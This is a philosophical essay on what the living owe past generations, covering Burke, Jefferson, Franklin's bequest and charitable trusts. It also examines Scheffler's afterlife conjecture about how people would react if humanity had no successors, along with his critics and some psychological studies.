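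Baier's position suits goods that earlier people gave to an open-ended series of recipients. Someone who plants a public wood for "the people of this town" gives it to later generations of townspeople as well as the present one, so those alive when the timber becomes valuable are not entitled to take everyone else's share. This explains why the intentions of the dead matter here without supposing that the dead have a claim to obedience. The explanation is narrow, though, because it rules out selling off the wood but still allows the town to put a playground in it.

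### Burke's partnership

Edmund Burke made a much broader claim in his 1790 attack on the French Revolution, calling society a partnership in science, art and virtue. He reasoned that because the partnership's ends take many generations to reach, the partners must include the dead and the unborn as well as the living. Thomas Paine answered the next year that the dead and the unborn are two "nonentities" who can never meet, and he saw no principle by which one could control the other for ever.

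Dees (2023), in *A Partnership for the Ages*, defends a modified version of Burke's idea. He concedes that the partnership cannot be a contract, because nobody signed it, the injured party is never present when the other breaks it, and anyone we appointed to enforce it for the absent would have a conflict of interest, being alive now herself. He compares it instead to a marriage. Doctors who share a practice dissolve it when it no longer benefits them, but spouses, even as their aims change, also want the marriage itself to last, because it lets each undertake things that would be too risky alone. Dees draws from this a consistency rule close to Thompson's, that no generation should impose an obligation on another that it would refuse to fulfil itself.

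That rule counts against heavy demands as well as supporting light ones. A generation that wants to revise its grandparents' constitution cannot expect its grandchildren to leave the revised one alone. Dees also restricts the partnership to societies with real continuity, so modern France, for instance, is not in partnership with ancient Gaul. On this view, we are partners with some of the dead but not most of them. Dees rejects Burke's reverence for tradition, and the partnership does not require it. If the common enterprise is to find things out and live well together, dropping an ancestor's mistaken project may serve that enterprise better than continuing the project.

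### The claims of the living

Thomas Jefferson argued the opposite in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He thought it self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living" and that the dead have neither powers nor rights over it. He also compared the relation between generations to that between independent nations, which makes a binding instruction from the dead resemble foreign rule. But a usufruct is a right to use something and take its fruits without damaging it, so Jefferson's principle still requires the living to leave the earth fit for their successors.

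In *Is it Moral to Respect the Wishes of the Dead*, the American philosopher Barry Lam imagines a country in which people could arrange in their wills to vote in every future election. Almost everybody would reject this, yet American law lets the wealthy direct spending long after they die. A donor can require a university to keep a professorship in parapsychology, or make grandchildren's inheritance conditional on marrying within a faith. Lam guesses that the wealth tied up in such wishes is "likely in the trillions" of dollars. He thinks people honour these wishes because they feel bound as if by a deathbed promise. But even a promise to a living person stops being binding when keeping it would do serious moral harm, and the law would not stop a widow from remarrying even if she had promised her dying husband that she wouldn't.

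Lam assumes that the dead can no longer gain or lose by what we spend, which defenders of posthumous interests deny. His better argument, which does not depend on this assumption, is that what does good changes with circumstances, and the dead cannot find out that circumstances have changed. For example, money for cancer research does good only while there is cancer.

Lechterman (2023), in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, reaches a more moderate conclusion from the same point. He discusses charitable trusts, in which trustees invest a sum and spend the returns on a purpose the donor chose, by default forever. In the United States, he reports, the number of foundations rose from 31,171 in 1985 to 92,990 in 2011, and their assets rose from $95 billion to $641 billion after adjusting for inflation. Lechterman argues that one reason to tolerate our contemporaries' eccentric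 charities is that they tolerate ours. This reason does not extend to these trusts, because we cannot impose our idea of the public good on donors who died in 1920, as they do on us.

He nevertheless defends allowing such gifts because they benefit donors during their lives and people who come later. An elderly supporter of a local theatre, for example, can keep her savings in case she falls ill and leave the theatre whatever remains at her death. Other philosophers he discusses, Chiara Cordelli and Rob Reich, add that foundations can pay for slow research and for preparation against unlikely disasters, which elected governments tend to neglect. These are good reasons for a practice of honouring bequests, but they depend on its effects on the living and the unborn, so they also justify changing a bequest when it no longer has those effects. Lechterman accepts this. He wants the law to stop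 past donors from restricting people on the basis of beliefs that have proved false. He thinks wider use of *cy-près*, the doctrine by which a court redirects an unworkable charitable gift to a similar purpose, would help but would not be enough.

Lawyers disagree about whether a fixed time limit would be better. The old rule against perpetuities limited how long a private owner could tie up property, and several American states have abolished or loosened it. *Curtailing Dead-Hand Control* (Waggoner, 2010) reports that the American Law Institute, an influential group of judges, practitioners and academics, called this movement ill advised in 2010. The Institute proposed confining a donor's control to two generations younger than the donor. A reply in the *Tulane Law Review*, *Which the Deader Hand?*, compares the rule to a medieval amputation saw and argues for more precise tools. This dispute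 mainly concerns family trusts, since the law has long let charitable trusts continue indefinitely, but charitable trusts raise a similar choice. A time limit is predictable but ends good trusts along with bad ones, while a power to amend can spare the good ones if courts use it sensibly.

### Franklin's two funds

Benjamin Franklin's will shows how much can change over the life of a long bequest. In a codicil of 1789 he left £1,000 each to Boston, where he was born, and Philadelphia, where he made his career. He remarked that he had never inherited a shilling from any ancestor, and so was free of the supposed obligation to pass an inheritance on. He made the gift because two friends had lent him the money to set up as a printer. The cities were to help others in the same way, lending between £15 and £60 at 5 per cent to married craftsmen under twenty-five who had completed an apprenticeship.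 Borrowers would repay a tenth of the loan each year, and the city would lend the money again.

At 5 per cent compound interest, £1,000 grows to about £131,000 in a century. Franklin asked each city to spend £100,000 of this on public works, and suggested piping water into Philadelphia from Wissahickon Creek. The remaining £31,000 would keep circulating for another hundred years and reach £4,061,000, which city and state would then divide and spend as they saw fit. He admitted that he might be flattering himself to suppose the plan would run uninterrupted for so long.

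It didn't run as he had planned. Factories replaced the workshops in which apprentices had trained, and fewer young men met his conditions. Boston's managers put much of the money into ordinary investments. After a century their fund held nearly $400,000, and the city used most of it to found a trade school, with a matching gift from Andrew Carnegie. Philadelphia gave its first payment to the Franklin Institute, a centre for science, and in the twentieth century lent the rest mostly as mortgages. When the two centuries ended in 1990, Boston had almost $5 million and Philadelphia just over $2 million, both well short of his projection. Philadelphia chose to spend its share on scholarships for local school-leavers, and Boston's fund went to the trade school.

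The cities do not seem to have defaulted on an obligation to Franklin, as they would have if they had owed him obedience to his terms. He wanted to help young people without money get a start in a skilled trade. By 1908 the apprentices he had meant the loans for no longer existed, and a school served his aim better. Unlike Alexander's villagers, the cities had also agreed to take on the project when they were free to refuse. Jefferson might object that the Bostonians of 1950 had agreed to nothing, but they could not have had the money free of conditions either. Without the trust, Franklin's heirs would have received the £1,000 in 1790 and probably spent it. The poor of 1850 had a better complaint, because they could see a growing fund in their own city and could not use it for food.

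### Sacrifices for posterity

Franklin gave up little by leaving £2,000, as he was rich and about to die. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard consider people who gave up far more, and argue that we would wrong them if we let humanity end. They address readers who believe that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody. On that view, extinction seems to wrong nobody if everyone alive agrees to bring it about, because the people who would have lived never exist. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that it would wrong our forebears, who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

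The argument rests on a case in which Jeff needs a new liver through no fault of his own. Michael, a stranger, gives him part of his own, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people think that Jeff has wronged Michael, and not just been foolish. Kaczmarek and Beard generalise from this case. If a person makes a great sacrifice that morality did not require, reasonably judging that it will enable somebody to achieve a greater good, the beneficiary wrongs that person by failing to promote that good.

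Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), objects that it is unclear what realising the benefits of a sacrifice means. She also denies that squandering a gift betrays anyone's trust when the parties made no agreement. On her view, if I give my neighbours a million dollars hoping they will start a college fund, and they buy a new kitchen, they have not betrayed me. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours do betray a trust, but may be justified in doing so. They argue that givers trust beneficiaries to respond to moral reasons rather than to the givers' wishes. They also argue that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, so there is no point at which we have finished making it worthwhile. Whether we are obliged to do more depends on how much difference we would make, how much we would have to give up, and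 how well the burden fits what we are already disposed to bear.

These limits keep the duty from becoming absurd, but they weaken it in the case Kaczmarek and Beard care about. Kaczmarek and Beard say that nobody can oblige us to accept a greater sacrifice than they accepted themselves, and that obligations to the past are decisive only if they are broadly in line with our own long-term interests. If humanity unanimously preferred to stop having children, continuing would require people to raise children they did not want. The soldiers and reformers of the past would still have some complaint, but probably not a decisive one. Their complaint has more force against a small group that gambles with everyone's survival for its own advantage, since the others never wanted to stop.

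Many people have also made sacrifices for unjust causes. A Confederate volunteer who died in 1863 may have sincerely believed that he was securing a good future for his grandchildren, in a society that kept slaves. Nobody owes it to him to restore slavery, and the account does not imply otherwise, because it requires beneficiaries to promote the good that a sacrifice made possible, and a slave state is not a good. One might also deny that he judged *reasonably*, but the first answer is safer, because a young man brought up among slaveholders might have reasoned well from what everyone around him told him. However, the first answer means that we must decide which causes were good before we can tell which of the dead we are indebted to, since their willingness to die does not by itself show that we owe them anything.

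Mixed cases are harder. Settlers who cleared a forest and went hungry so that their children could farm created something of value, but they did so on land from which others had been driven. Their descendants may owe it to them not to waste the farm, but may also have a duty to return it to the dispossessed. Gratitude to the settlers could hardly outweigh the claim of the people whose land it was. So even when a real sacrifice has produced something good, someone other than the beneficiary can be entitled to decide what happens to it.

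The account also leaves out people whom others sacrificed. The slaves who built a port gave up nothing voluntarily, so they did not go beyond the call of duty, and as Kaczmarek and Beard word their principle, the port's later inhabitants do not owe it to them to continue anything. Yet if the past has claims on us, theirs are surely among the strongest. Perhaps we owe them something else. Knutzen (2023) argues in *Unfinished Business* that past injustice gives us reason to remember it and make amends, but no reason to keep the species going. He looks for a reason to keep it going in undertakings such as science, which has made most of its great discoveries within a few centuries and may be near its beginning. On his view, extinction would be bad partly because it would leave valuable work undone, even if nobody had suffered for that work.

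If Knutzen is right, a scientist in 2106 has good reason to take up the cancer researcher's finding whether or not he owes her anything. The debt would matter mainly when two lines of work are equally promising and only one was hers, or when he has built his own career on her data. In those cases it seems fair for him to give her work some preference. If her approach turns out to be worse for patients, he should abandon it, and since she wanted a cure, she would have little reason to object.

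## How people would react if humanity were about to end

The cancer researcher may get something from later generations whether or not they owe her anything, because expecting them to exist may be part of what keeps her working. Most of us take their existence so much for granted that it is hard to tell how much we rely on it. In his lectures *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) tries to find out by imagining that we knew later generations would never exist.

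Scheffler uses "collective afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after we have died. He does not believe that anyone survives death. In his afterlife conjecture, he predicts that people who learned there would be no collective afterlife would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them, and become emotionally detached from them. Whether they would be right to react this way is a separate question.

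### Two ways for humanity to end

In the doomsday scenario, you will live a normal lifespan, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler doubts that many people would be indifferent because they wouldn't be alive to see it, or that many would weigh the end of love and friendship against the end of torture and genocide before deciding whether the news was bad. He thinks most would feel what he calls, with deliberate understatement, "profound dismay". He takes this to show that we care about more than our own experiences and do not simply want whatever has the best consequences overall. Nozick had drawn the first conclusion from his thought experiment about a machine that could give people any experience they wanted.

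But the asteroid would also kill your children and friends, and horror at their deaths could account for most of the dismay. Scheffler therefore adds the infertility scenario, in which people can no longer have children. Everyone already alive can still reach old age, and humanity ends when the last of them dies. Nobody you love dies early, and the people who are never born are strangers to you, so grief for loved ones cannot explain your reaction. Nations and religions would still die out, though, and Scheffler accepts that people's attachment to them would be part of the distress.

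If the last births took place in 2026, the youngest people alive in 2106 would be eighty. There would be fewer and fewer doctors to provide the researcher's treatment and patients to receive it.

Scheffler takes the infertility scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), set in 2021, more than twenty-five years after the last recorded birth. An authoritarian British government promises people freedom from fear, want and boredom, but struggles to relieve their boredom. The main character, an Oxford don called Theo Faron, recalls a rise in suicides and then a general listlessness. The government opens pornography shops to keep up interest in sex in case fertility returns, and people lavish attention on dolls and pets. Theo seldom manages to enjoy books, music or wine. Scheffler finds this broadly plausible without insisting on the details. He grants that James has no special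 authority on the subject, except that she had thought hard about it and needed to convince her readers.

### Which activities would suffer

Scheffler is most confident that people would lose motivation for long-term research and reform. He expects a project to be especially vulnerable if its success may lie far in the future, or if its value comes from benefiting many people over a long time. Cancer research meets both conditions. Even a cure discovered tomorrow would help few people if the world were about to end. Much political activism and work on making buildings safer in earthquakes would lose support for similar reasons.

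Scheffler agrees that people would obviously give up a goal they knew to be unreachable, but he finds it striking that so many happily pursue goals they expect others to reach after they are dead. The researcher would think her work futile if everyone else were about to die, even though she does not think it futile because she herself will die.

Some long-term aims don't depend on later generations. Altshuler's example in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* is protecting the African rhino from people. This would be pointless if an asteroid were about to kill both people and rhinos. But if people could no longer have children, it might become more urgent, and it would have a clear end, because the rhinos would need protection only until the last people died.

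The effect on creative and scholarly work is less clear. A novelist in the doomsday scenario would have readers for the rest of her life, but could not hope that anyone would discover her book a century later. Scheffler suspects that many writers and artists have a future audience in mind, even if only an imaginary one. He leaves open whether historians and theoretical physicists would carry on as before.

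Scheffler is more confident about traditions, which he describes as practices for preserving what people value beyond a single lifetime. An organ builder who trains an apprentice normally expects the apprentice to train somebody else. In an infertile world, they would both know the craft was about to end. The same goes for work meant to help a particular people or nation flourish. He also thinks fewer people would want children in the doomsday scenario, since the children would die no later than thirty days after their parents.

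The most disputed part of the prediction concerns reading, food, sex and play, which seem rewarding whatever happens later. Scheffler suggests that they might become less rewarding because we value them as parts of a good life, and our idea of a whole human life may assume that it belongs to a continuing chain of generations. If so, we cannot be sure that reading *The Catcher in the Rye* or eating an excellent meal would be as rewarding without that chain. Games might also become less enjoyable, even though putting a hotel on a Monopoly square never really mattered and so could not matter less. Part of the pleasure of a game is a rest from things that do matter, and this pleasure might disappear if few things seemed to matter.

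Scheffler allows for some exceptions. People would still want relief from severe pain. They would still value their friends, perhaps more than before, although friends who had lost interest in everything else might have less to share.

### Why people might lose interest

Scheffler explains these reactions by describing what valuing something involves. A person who values a choir not only believes it is good, but is also pleased when it sings well and treats a shortage of tenors as a reason to look for some. Normally she also wants it to last. Scheffler sees "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it preserved. She can hope that others will look after the choir when she dies, but extinction would remove that hope. Scheffler adds that people like to feel they have a place in the future. If their friends and communities survive them, the future seems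 like a party they had to leave early. If not, it seems alien and empty.

This explains dismay better than it explains apathy. Suppose a gardener learns that a new road will cover her garden next year. She may be miserable and still spend every evening there, perhaps more attentively than before. Knowing that something will end does not always make it less worth having now, even if we want it to last. To explain apathy, Scheffler needs the future to be part of the activity's point. It clearly is in cancer research, and probably is in the organ builder's work. To explain why people would lose interest in a good dinner, he has to rely on his more speculative suggestion about the chain of generations.

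### Work that people enjoy for itself

Harry Frankfurt, a philosopher who commented on the lectures, thought the prediction went too far. He argued that we value some things for their own sake, so their value to us does not depend wholly on anything else. Altshuler quotes his remark that producing a marvellous painting, string quartet or novel may be "enormously satisfying to the artist" even if doomsday leaves nobody to admire it. He made a similar point about research, which some people enjoy because they like difficult problems.

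In reply, Altshuler distinguishes valuing a thing from valuing the work of producing more of it. A philosopher might still think philosophy worthwhile but see no point in writing another article. Altshuler imagines Frankfurt alone with a quill and a scroll on an island that the sea will cover shortly after his death. He suspects that most people in that position would not bother to write a reply to Scheffler, because part of our satisfaction comes from making something for an audience.

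Unlike the island, however, the doomsday scenario leaves Frankfurt's contemporaries in place. Altshuler anticipates this objection and answers that admiration must last to show that a work is good and not just fashionable. That seems true for a novelist who hopes to write a classic, but not for a choir singer who is content if the people in the hall enjoy the performance, so Frankfurt is probably right about the singer. Altshuler himself allows that a few artists may have such a strong need to express themselves that they would work without any audience.

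According to the study questions in Oxford University Press' *How the Afterlife Matters*, Frankfurt also expected people's reactions to differ. Scheffler would not deny this. He explains that by "we" he means himself and however many others share his attitudes. This is honest, but it makes his conjecture about how "we" would react hard to refute, because anyone who would still sing cheerfully in a choir can be excluded from the group.

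### The researcher who alone knows

Fausto Corvino, who thinks that we need later generations mainly for economic reasons, varied the infertility scenario to separate the loss of successors from its social effects. In his version, aliens secretly release a virus that will make everyone infertile and that no laboratory can detect. They tell one person, a cancer researcher who loves her job, and threaten to kill her if she makes it public within a year.

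Corvino sorts people's reasons for working into three groups. "Career" covers pay, working conditions and how well the job suits the person. "Community" is the recognition the work brings from other people, and "cause" is the good it does in the world. The researcher has lost the cause, but she keeps her salary, her colleagues' respect and her interest in the problems. Corvino takes surveys of employees to suggest that career and community usually matter more to people than cause, and he concludes that losing the cause need not make her stop. In his sequel she confides in a friend, a historian, who waits until the year is over and then warns the authorities. Corvino expects her to give up only after her funders withdraw and other people begin to see her research as a selfish hobby.

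This is a good reply to anyone who predicts that people would quit their laboratories on hearing the news. But Scheffler's conjecture also covers what people think and feel about their work. Someone who keeps working for the salary and the puzzles, knowing that no future patient will benefit, has already lost much of her confidence in her work, and Corvino agrees that she has lost something important. Her attendance is also poor evidence of her motives, since the aliens have given her a strong reason to behave normally, and her colleagues would ask why if she resigned in the first week.

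Corvino's variant raises the possibility that the apathy in James's novel comes less from each person's thoughts about an empty future than from closed schools, lost jobs and gloomy neighbours. The public version of the scenario includes both influences, so we can't use it to separate their effects.

### Other explanations for the distress

Scheffler also considers whether people would dread the end of humanity because they feared for their own old age. When the youngest people in an infertile world grew old, nobody would be left to nurse them or grow their food. In the meantime, that prospect might make them less willing to support their own elders, so people of every age would have selfish reasons for dread. Scheffler accepts that this partly explains the reaction. To rule out this fear, he supposes that robots will look after the last generation in comfort, and he finds it incredible that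 people would then face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths.

The shock of the news might also explain the distress. People in the infertility scenario grew up believing that humanity would continue, then learned that it would not. We have always known that we will die, so perhaps people who had always known that they were the last generation would be as calm about it as we are about our own deaths. Scheffler thinks it more likely that they would never gain confidence in the value of their activities. This reply is less persuasive than his answer about old age. Children who grew up while the universities were closing might never think of becoming cancer researchers, and might care about other things without any sense of loss.

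One critic argues that Scheffler underestimates how much a good ending matters. Perhaps the doomsday scenario disturbs us because an asteroid is a bad way for the human story to end. A reader can dislike a novel's abrupt last chapter without wanting the novel to go on forever. If humanity ended well, having settled its quarrels and said its goodbyes, we might mind much less.

The infertility scenario partly answers this suggestion, because the end comes slowly and nobody dies violently, though it is hardly a happy ending. A better answer is to apply the suggestion to particular activities. Even if humanity ended gracefully, nobody would be alive to use the researcher's finding, so she would still have lost her main reason for pursuing it. But a bad ending may well explain the general gloom that spoils Theo's wine and music. The conjecture would then remain secure for research and traditions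 but be weaker for pleasures such as these, where it was already most doubtful.

### Whether people would find new things to value

J. D. Gray argued in 2017 that the infertility scenario supports the opposite conclusion. Gray points out that Scheffler needs this scenario because the doomsday scenario alone mixes concern for humanity with concern for loved ones. But in the infertile world as Gray imagines it, people still value things, though different ones. Working on a problem that nobody will ever solve could still be a worthwhile use of one's mind. The last people alive would suffer, but Gray attributes this to loneliness, which shows that people need somebody to talk to rather than later generations.

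Scheffler and Gray could both be right, because the conjecture is about many activities, not all. If the cancer researcher closed her laboratory and spent her time cooking for elderly neighbours, she would have lost something she valued and found something new to value. Scheffler and Gray disagree about how well the new things would make up for the old ones. In James's novel, the dolls and pets are poor substitutes for babies. Another novel could show people becoming kinder to each other when they have no future generations to provide for, and readers might find that just as believable.

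### Whether the reaction would show that we are unselfish

Scheffler draws a further conclusion about egoism: in some respects, the existence of strangers who are not yet born matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will die before very long, yet world leaders hold no crisis meetings about it, and most people go on finding their lives worthwhile. In the infertility scenario, people would live as long as they would have anyway, but nobody else would be born, and they would regard that as a catastrophe.

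Altshuler objects that it is unfair to compare our reaction to our own mortality with how we would react if humanity were about to end. We have always known that we are mortal, and have chosen our projects accordingly. A sudden discovery that humanity is about to end is more like people who believed they were immortal discovering that they will die. One of them might have set out to sail round the universe to see whether it is infinite, and such projects would collapse at once. Even ordinary people who learn that they will die soon often have to give up a great deal. So our usual calm about mortality may show only that our plans already allow for it, partly by relying on others to finish what we start.

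This seems right. It undermines the claim that we care more about strangers than about ourselves, but it leaves the afterlife conjecture just as plausible. Altshuler accepts the conjecture, and argues that our concern for later people is a concern for our own survival, since we hope to leave traces among them. Frankfurt also questioned whether the wish for humanity to continue is as altruistic as it looks. According to the review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he suggested that we may have this wish only because natural selection favoured it. Scheffler answers such evolutionary explanations well by pointing out that explaining where a desire came from does not show that it isn't genuine. The motive also makes little difference to what successors do for us. A researcher who wants later scientists to remember her name depends on their existence just as much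 as one who wants to save their patients.

### What psychologists have found

No one seems to have measured whether people find their own work and pastimes less worthwhile when presented with either scenario. Researchers who study attitudes to human extinction have mostly asked other questions.

The best-known study, published by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber in 2019, asked how bad people think extinction would be. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes two of the study's samples. Almost 80 per cent of 183 Americans thought extinction would be bad, and participants strongly agreed that we have a moral obligation to prevent it. The researchers then gave 1,251 members of the British public five variations on a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. The first group ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's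 population, and one that immediately kills everyone. Most people ranked no catastrophe as best and everyone dying as worst.

These judgements about which outcome is worse don't show whether the participants would lose interest in their jobs or hobbies if they knew the worst one was coming. Someone can think extinction is the greatest possible disaster and still intend to keep up her garden until it happens. Also, the catastrophes that the first group ranked kill billions of living people, so the answers may reflect horror at those deaths, which Scheffler designed the infertility scenario to exclude.

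An experiment based on terror management theory gives slightly more direct evidence. According to the theory, people who think about their own death defend their culture more strongly, because belonging to something that will outlast them gives them a kind of symbolic immortality. Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast (2025), in *Apocalypse Now*, showed participants an apocalyptic, destructive or neutral video and prompted some of them to think about their own mortality. Death was most on the minds of participants who both saw the apocalyptic video and received the prompt. Yet among those who received the prompt, the apocalyptic video made participants defend their worldview *less*. An earlier conference poster, *Thoughts of Human Extinction under Mortality Salience Reduce Worldview Defense* (Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast, 2024), reported that the destructive video did not produce this combination of more thoughts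 of death and weaker worldview defense. The effect therefore seems to come from the thought of extinction and not just from scenes of destruction.

This fits Scheffler's suggestion that traditions help people come to terms with death only while they expect the traditions to last. It supports the wider conjecture only weakly, because defending one's culture differs from finding one's daily activities worthwhile, and watching a video does not make people believe that humanity is about to end.

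*Valuing the "Afterlife"* (2023) acknowledges that, judging by how we act, we may not seem to value future generations much compared with present ones. This might seem to count against Scheffler, but we could depend heavily on there being later generations and still do little for them, because we assume they will exist. People similarly give little thought to their water supply until it fails.

Evidence about bereavement fits the conjecture less well. Scheffler mentions the philosopher Dan Moller, who drew on findings that people are surprisingly resilient after losing a husband or wife. Scheffler replies that Moller is concerned with how people react to actual losses, whereas he is concerned with how they react to the prospect of loss. Even so, if people recover from bereavement better than we would expect, they might also adapt better to the prospect of extinction. Susan Wolf, another of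 Scheffler's commentators, thought that the news would be disorienting at first but that there was no good reason why people should not in time "snap out of it". However, a widow usually recovers among friends and colleagues whose lives are going on much as before, whereas in an infertile world they would all have had the same news.

Some people have actually believed that the end might be near. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that much biblical teaching assumes human life could end at any time, yet still insists on compassion and on helping those in distress. Believers who took this seriously did not all become apathetic. But many of them expected God to provide something better, and Scheffler initially limits his claims to people who do not believe in a personal afterlife.

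Scheffler admits that guesses about such remote situations are unreliable and impossible to verify. A survey could at least find out how many people share his guesses. It might ask nurses, bricklayers and novelists how worthwhile their work would seem if no more children were going to be born and, separately, whether they would keep doing it.

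## Whether lives would be worth less without successors

Suppose such a survey found that most nurses, bricklayers and novelists would lose heart if no more children were going to be born. We would still not know whether they were right to lose heart, or whether their lives would actually be worse. It is easy to confuse three claims here:

1. People without successors would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities.
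2. They would be right to, because those activities really would be worth less.
3. Their lives as wholes would be worse than if they had had successors.

The first claim, Scheffler's afterlife conjecture, is a prediction about psychology, and it could be true even if the second were false. A man whose wife has just died may see no point in his vegetable garden, but the garden is worth as much as before, and a year later he may say so. Similarly, the second claim could be true even if the third were false. If the cancer researcher stops working on her finding because no patient will benefit from it, she is probably right to do so, but she may spend the rest of her life on something just as good.

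### What a loss of confidence would prove

Scheffler accepts that his prediction directly supports only the first claim. To connect it with the second, he imagines an all-powerful being who offers to restore people's enthusiasm, either by giving humanity a future again or by giving people a drug that makes them falsely believe it has one. Scheffler expects people to think the drug a much worse offer, because it would only make their activities seem worthwhile. If he is right, people believe that the value of what they do depends on actually having successors, not just on expecting them. Scheffler acknowledges that this belief could be wrong.

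Scheffler finds it implausible that they would be wrong about cancer research, or about work meant to keep a community alive. He is less certain about scholarship, such as when a historian loses confidence in his planned research on Bulgarian military history, or a political philosopher no longer sees the point of another article on John Rawls. He is tempted to say they have discovered that the value of their work depended more than they realised on its place in a continuing human history. But the widower who loses interest in his garden hasn't discovered that gardening is worth less. To tell the two kinds of case apart, we need a reason why the work would be worth less, beyond people's feeling that it would be. For cancer research, the obvious reason is that there would be no patients. The historian's reason is weaker, because his book might still interest readers for fifty years, though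 nobody would build on it after that.

Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn’t Be So Bad*, describes an artist who has no such reason. Alice is carving a large ice sculpture for an exhibition that lasts one night. The sculpture will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests will not discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much as she expected. Timmerman believes Alice would be mistaken to think it less worth carving because the tradition of sculpture will die out, though he allows that reasonable people disagree. He seems right about this sculpture, but the end of the tradition would matter much more if Alice were training an apprentice.

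### The boy who stopped doing his homework

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports a more general doubt that Susan Wolf raised in her comments on the lectures. Humanity will certainly end one day, yet hardly anyone concludes that our lives are empty now. She asked why an early end should make them empty if a late one does not.

Scheffler had already discussed this difficulty in the lectures, using a scene from Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*. Alvy Singer, aged nine, has stopped doing his homework because he has read that the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. His mother takes him to a doctor and protests that Brooklyn is not expanding. The doctor tells Alvy it won't happen for billions of years. Scheffler thinks the scene is funny because the end is so remote, and that Alvy might have a point if it were near. In a radio interview, Central Florida Public Media's *A Philosopher's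 Afterlife* (2013), he suggested ten or twenty years away.

According to Scheffler, we need humanity to survive for a long and indefinite time after our deaths, but we do not insist that it last forever. He is not sure we have a reason for drawing the line there, and he suspects that we do not know how to think about billions of years when deciding what matters in daily life. This may explain our calm about humanity's eventual end, but it does not justify it, and if it were the full explanation, Alvy might be the only person in the doctor's office who had understood the situation.

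A better answer for many activities is that they need a future of limited length. The researcher needs people to develop her treatment by 2106, and then some generations of patients. Her work does not depend on anybody being alive in two billion years, so an early end to humanity would deprive her of something that a late end would not. Mark Johnston, reviewing the book of the lectures for Boston Review, notes an awkward consequence. If the future supports our activities only in this way, each of us may have a selfish reason to hope that humanity lasts a few generations longer, but none to care what happens after that.

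This answer does not work for a good dinner or an afternoon with a novel, because neither takes several generations to complete. If the end of humanity in a century would make a dinner less worth eating, it is hard to see why humanity's end in a million years would not. Wolf's challenge is strongest in these cases. It is more sensible to conclude that the dinner would keep its value than that it has none now. Wolf also thought that people facing the end together might feel more solidarity and want to help those close to them. Helping them would be worthwhile however few years were left.

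### Whether other projects could make up for the loss

Timmerman accepts that some activities would lose much of their value, but denies that people's lives would have to be worse as a result. Suppose a young cancer researcher reasonably expects her life to have a certain total value, then learns that there will be no later generations, so her research will contribute less than she thought. Other projects would compensate her if they brought the total back to at least what she expected. Timmerman argues that such projects would probably be available to most people, provided society did not collapse, the world still had its present population when the news came, and most people had many years left to live.

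Timmerman gives four reasons. First, most people don't work mainly for future generations, and he cites figures suggesting that the most common jobs at every income level serve people who are already alive. Second, new kinds of worthwhile work would appear, such as counselling the distressed and helping people change careers. Third, people could stop making sacrifices for posterity. Fourth, much important work already needs doing, above all relieving extreme poverty, which he says affects more than a billion people. If one cancer researcher resigns, somebody equally able will probably replace her, whereas her donations or her work for a poverty charity might save children who would otherwise have died.

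The argument from sacrifices is the weakest of these. Timmerman says there would be no moral reason to care for the environment and that people could drive inefficient cars as much as they liked. But a baby born in the last year of births might live for eighty years and would need clean air. Timmerman also grants that extra comfort need not give anyone's life more meaning. The argument from poverty is much better. Someone aged thirty when the births stopped could spend a whole career relieving poverty. But the youngest people would have fewer and fewer others to help, and Timmerman accepts that there would be fewer compensating projects as the population fell.

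A further difficulty is that the researcher could have worked on poverty all along. Timmerman answers with a story about the Griswolds, a family who spend years studying art before a trip to the Louvre. The museum burns down the night before their visit, so they go cycling and see Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than they would have had otherwise. They could have chosen that holiday anyway, but they wouldn't have, so the fire was good for them. Similarly, bad news might lead the researcher to a better life than the one she had planned.

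This shows that the researcher's life need not go worse than she expected, but she may still lose something by having no successors. Without them, cancer research is no longer worth choosing, which leaves her the relief of poverty and a few new kinds of work that the crisis creates. Unless that new work is very good, the best life open to her is no better than before, even if the life she actually leads is better.

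The Griswolds also help explain why people might reasonably be upset about the end of humanity even if it made nobody's life worse. It is natural for them to regret the wasted preparation and the paintings they will never see, even though they enjoyed themselves more in the end. Timmerman thinks it is fitting to regret losing good things that we reasonably expected and that are central to who we are now. People who had arranged their lives around having children would have lost something of this kind, as would teachers and paediatricians. He supports this with a case from Jeff McMahan, in which a twenty-year-old has a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more years, but would also wipe out her memory and change her character completely. Those years might be very good, but she might still have reason to dread the treatment, because nothing she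 cares about now would be part of them.

Timmerman adds an impartial reason for regret. He imagines that astronomers expect intelligent beings to appear on a distant planet in 2030 and flourish there for hundreds of millions of years, but a black hole destroys the planet just before they would have appeared. Nobody on Earth is worse off, and the beings never exist to suffer the loss. Indifference would still seem wrong, because the universe will contain much less good than we had reason to expect. If Timmerman is right, dismay at the end of humanity could be fitting even if the last people lived as well as we do, so it is poor evidence that their lives would be worse.

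### Comparing lives with and without successors

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves questioned the comparison between lives with and without successors in a review of Scheffler's later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018). Given that there will be later generations, we may lead better lives by responding to that fact, for example by doing research that will help them. But Scheffler needs the further claim that we can lead better lives if later generations exist than if they don't. Greaves was prepared to grant this for the sake of argument, but thought it far from obvious.

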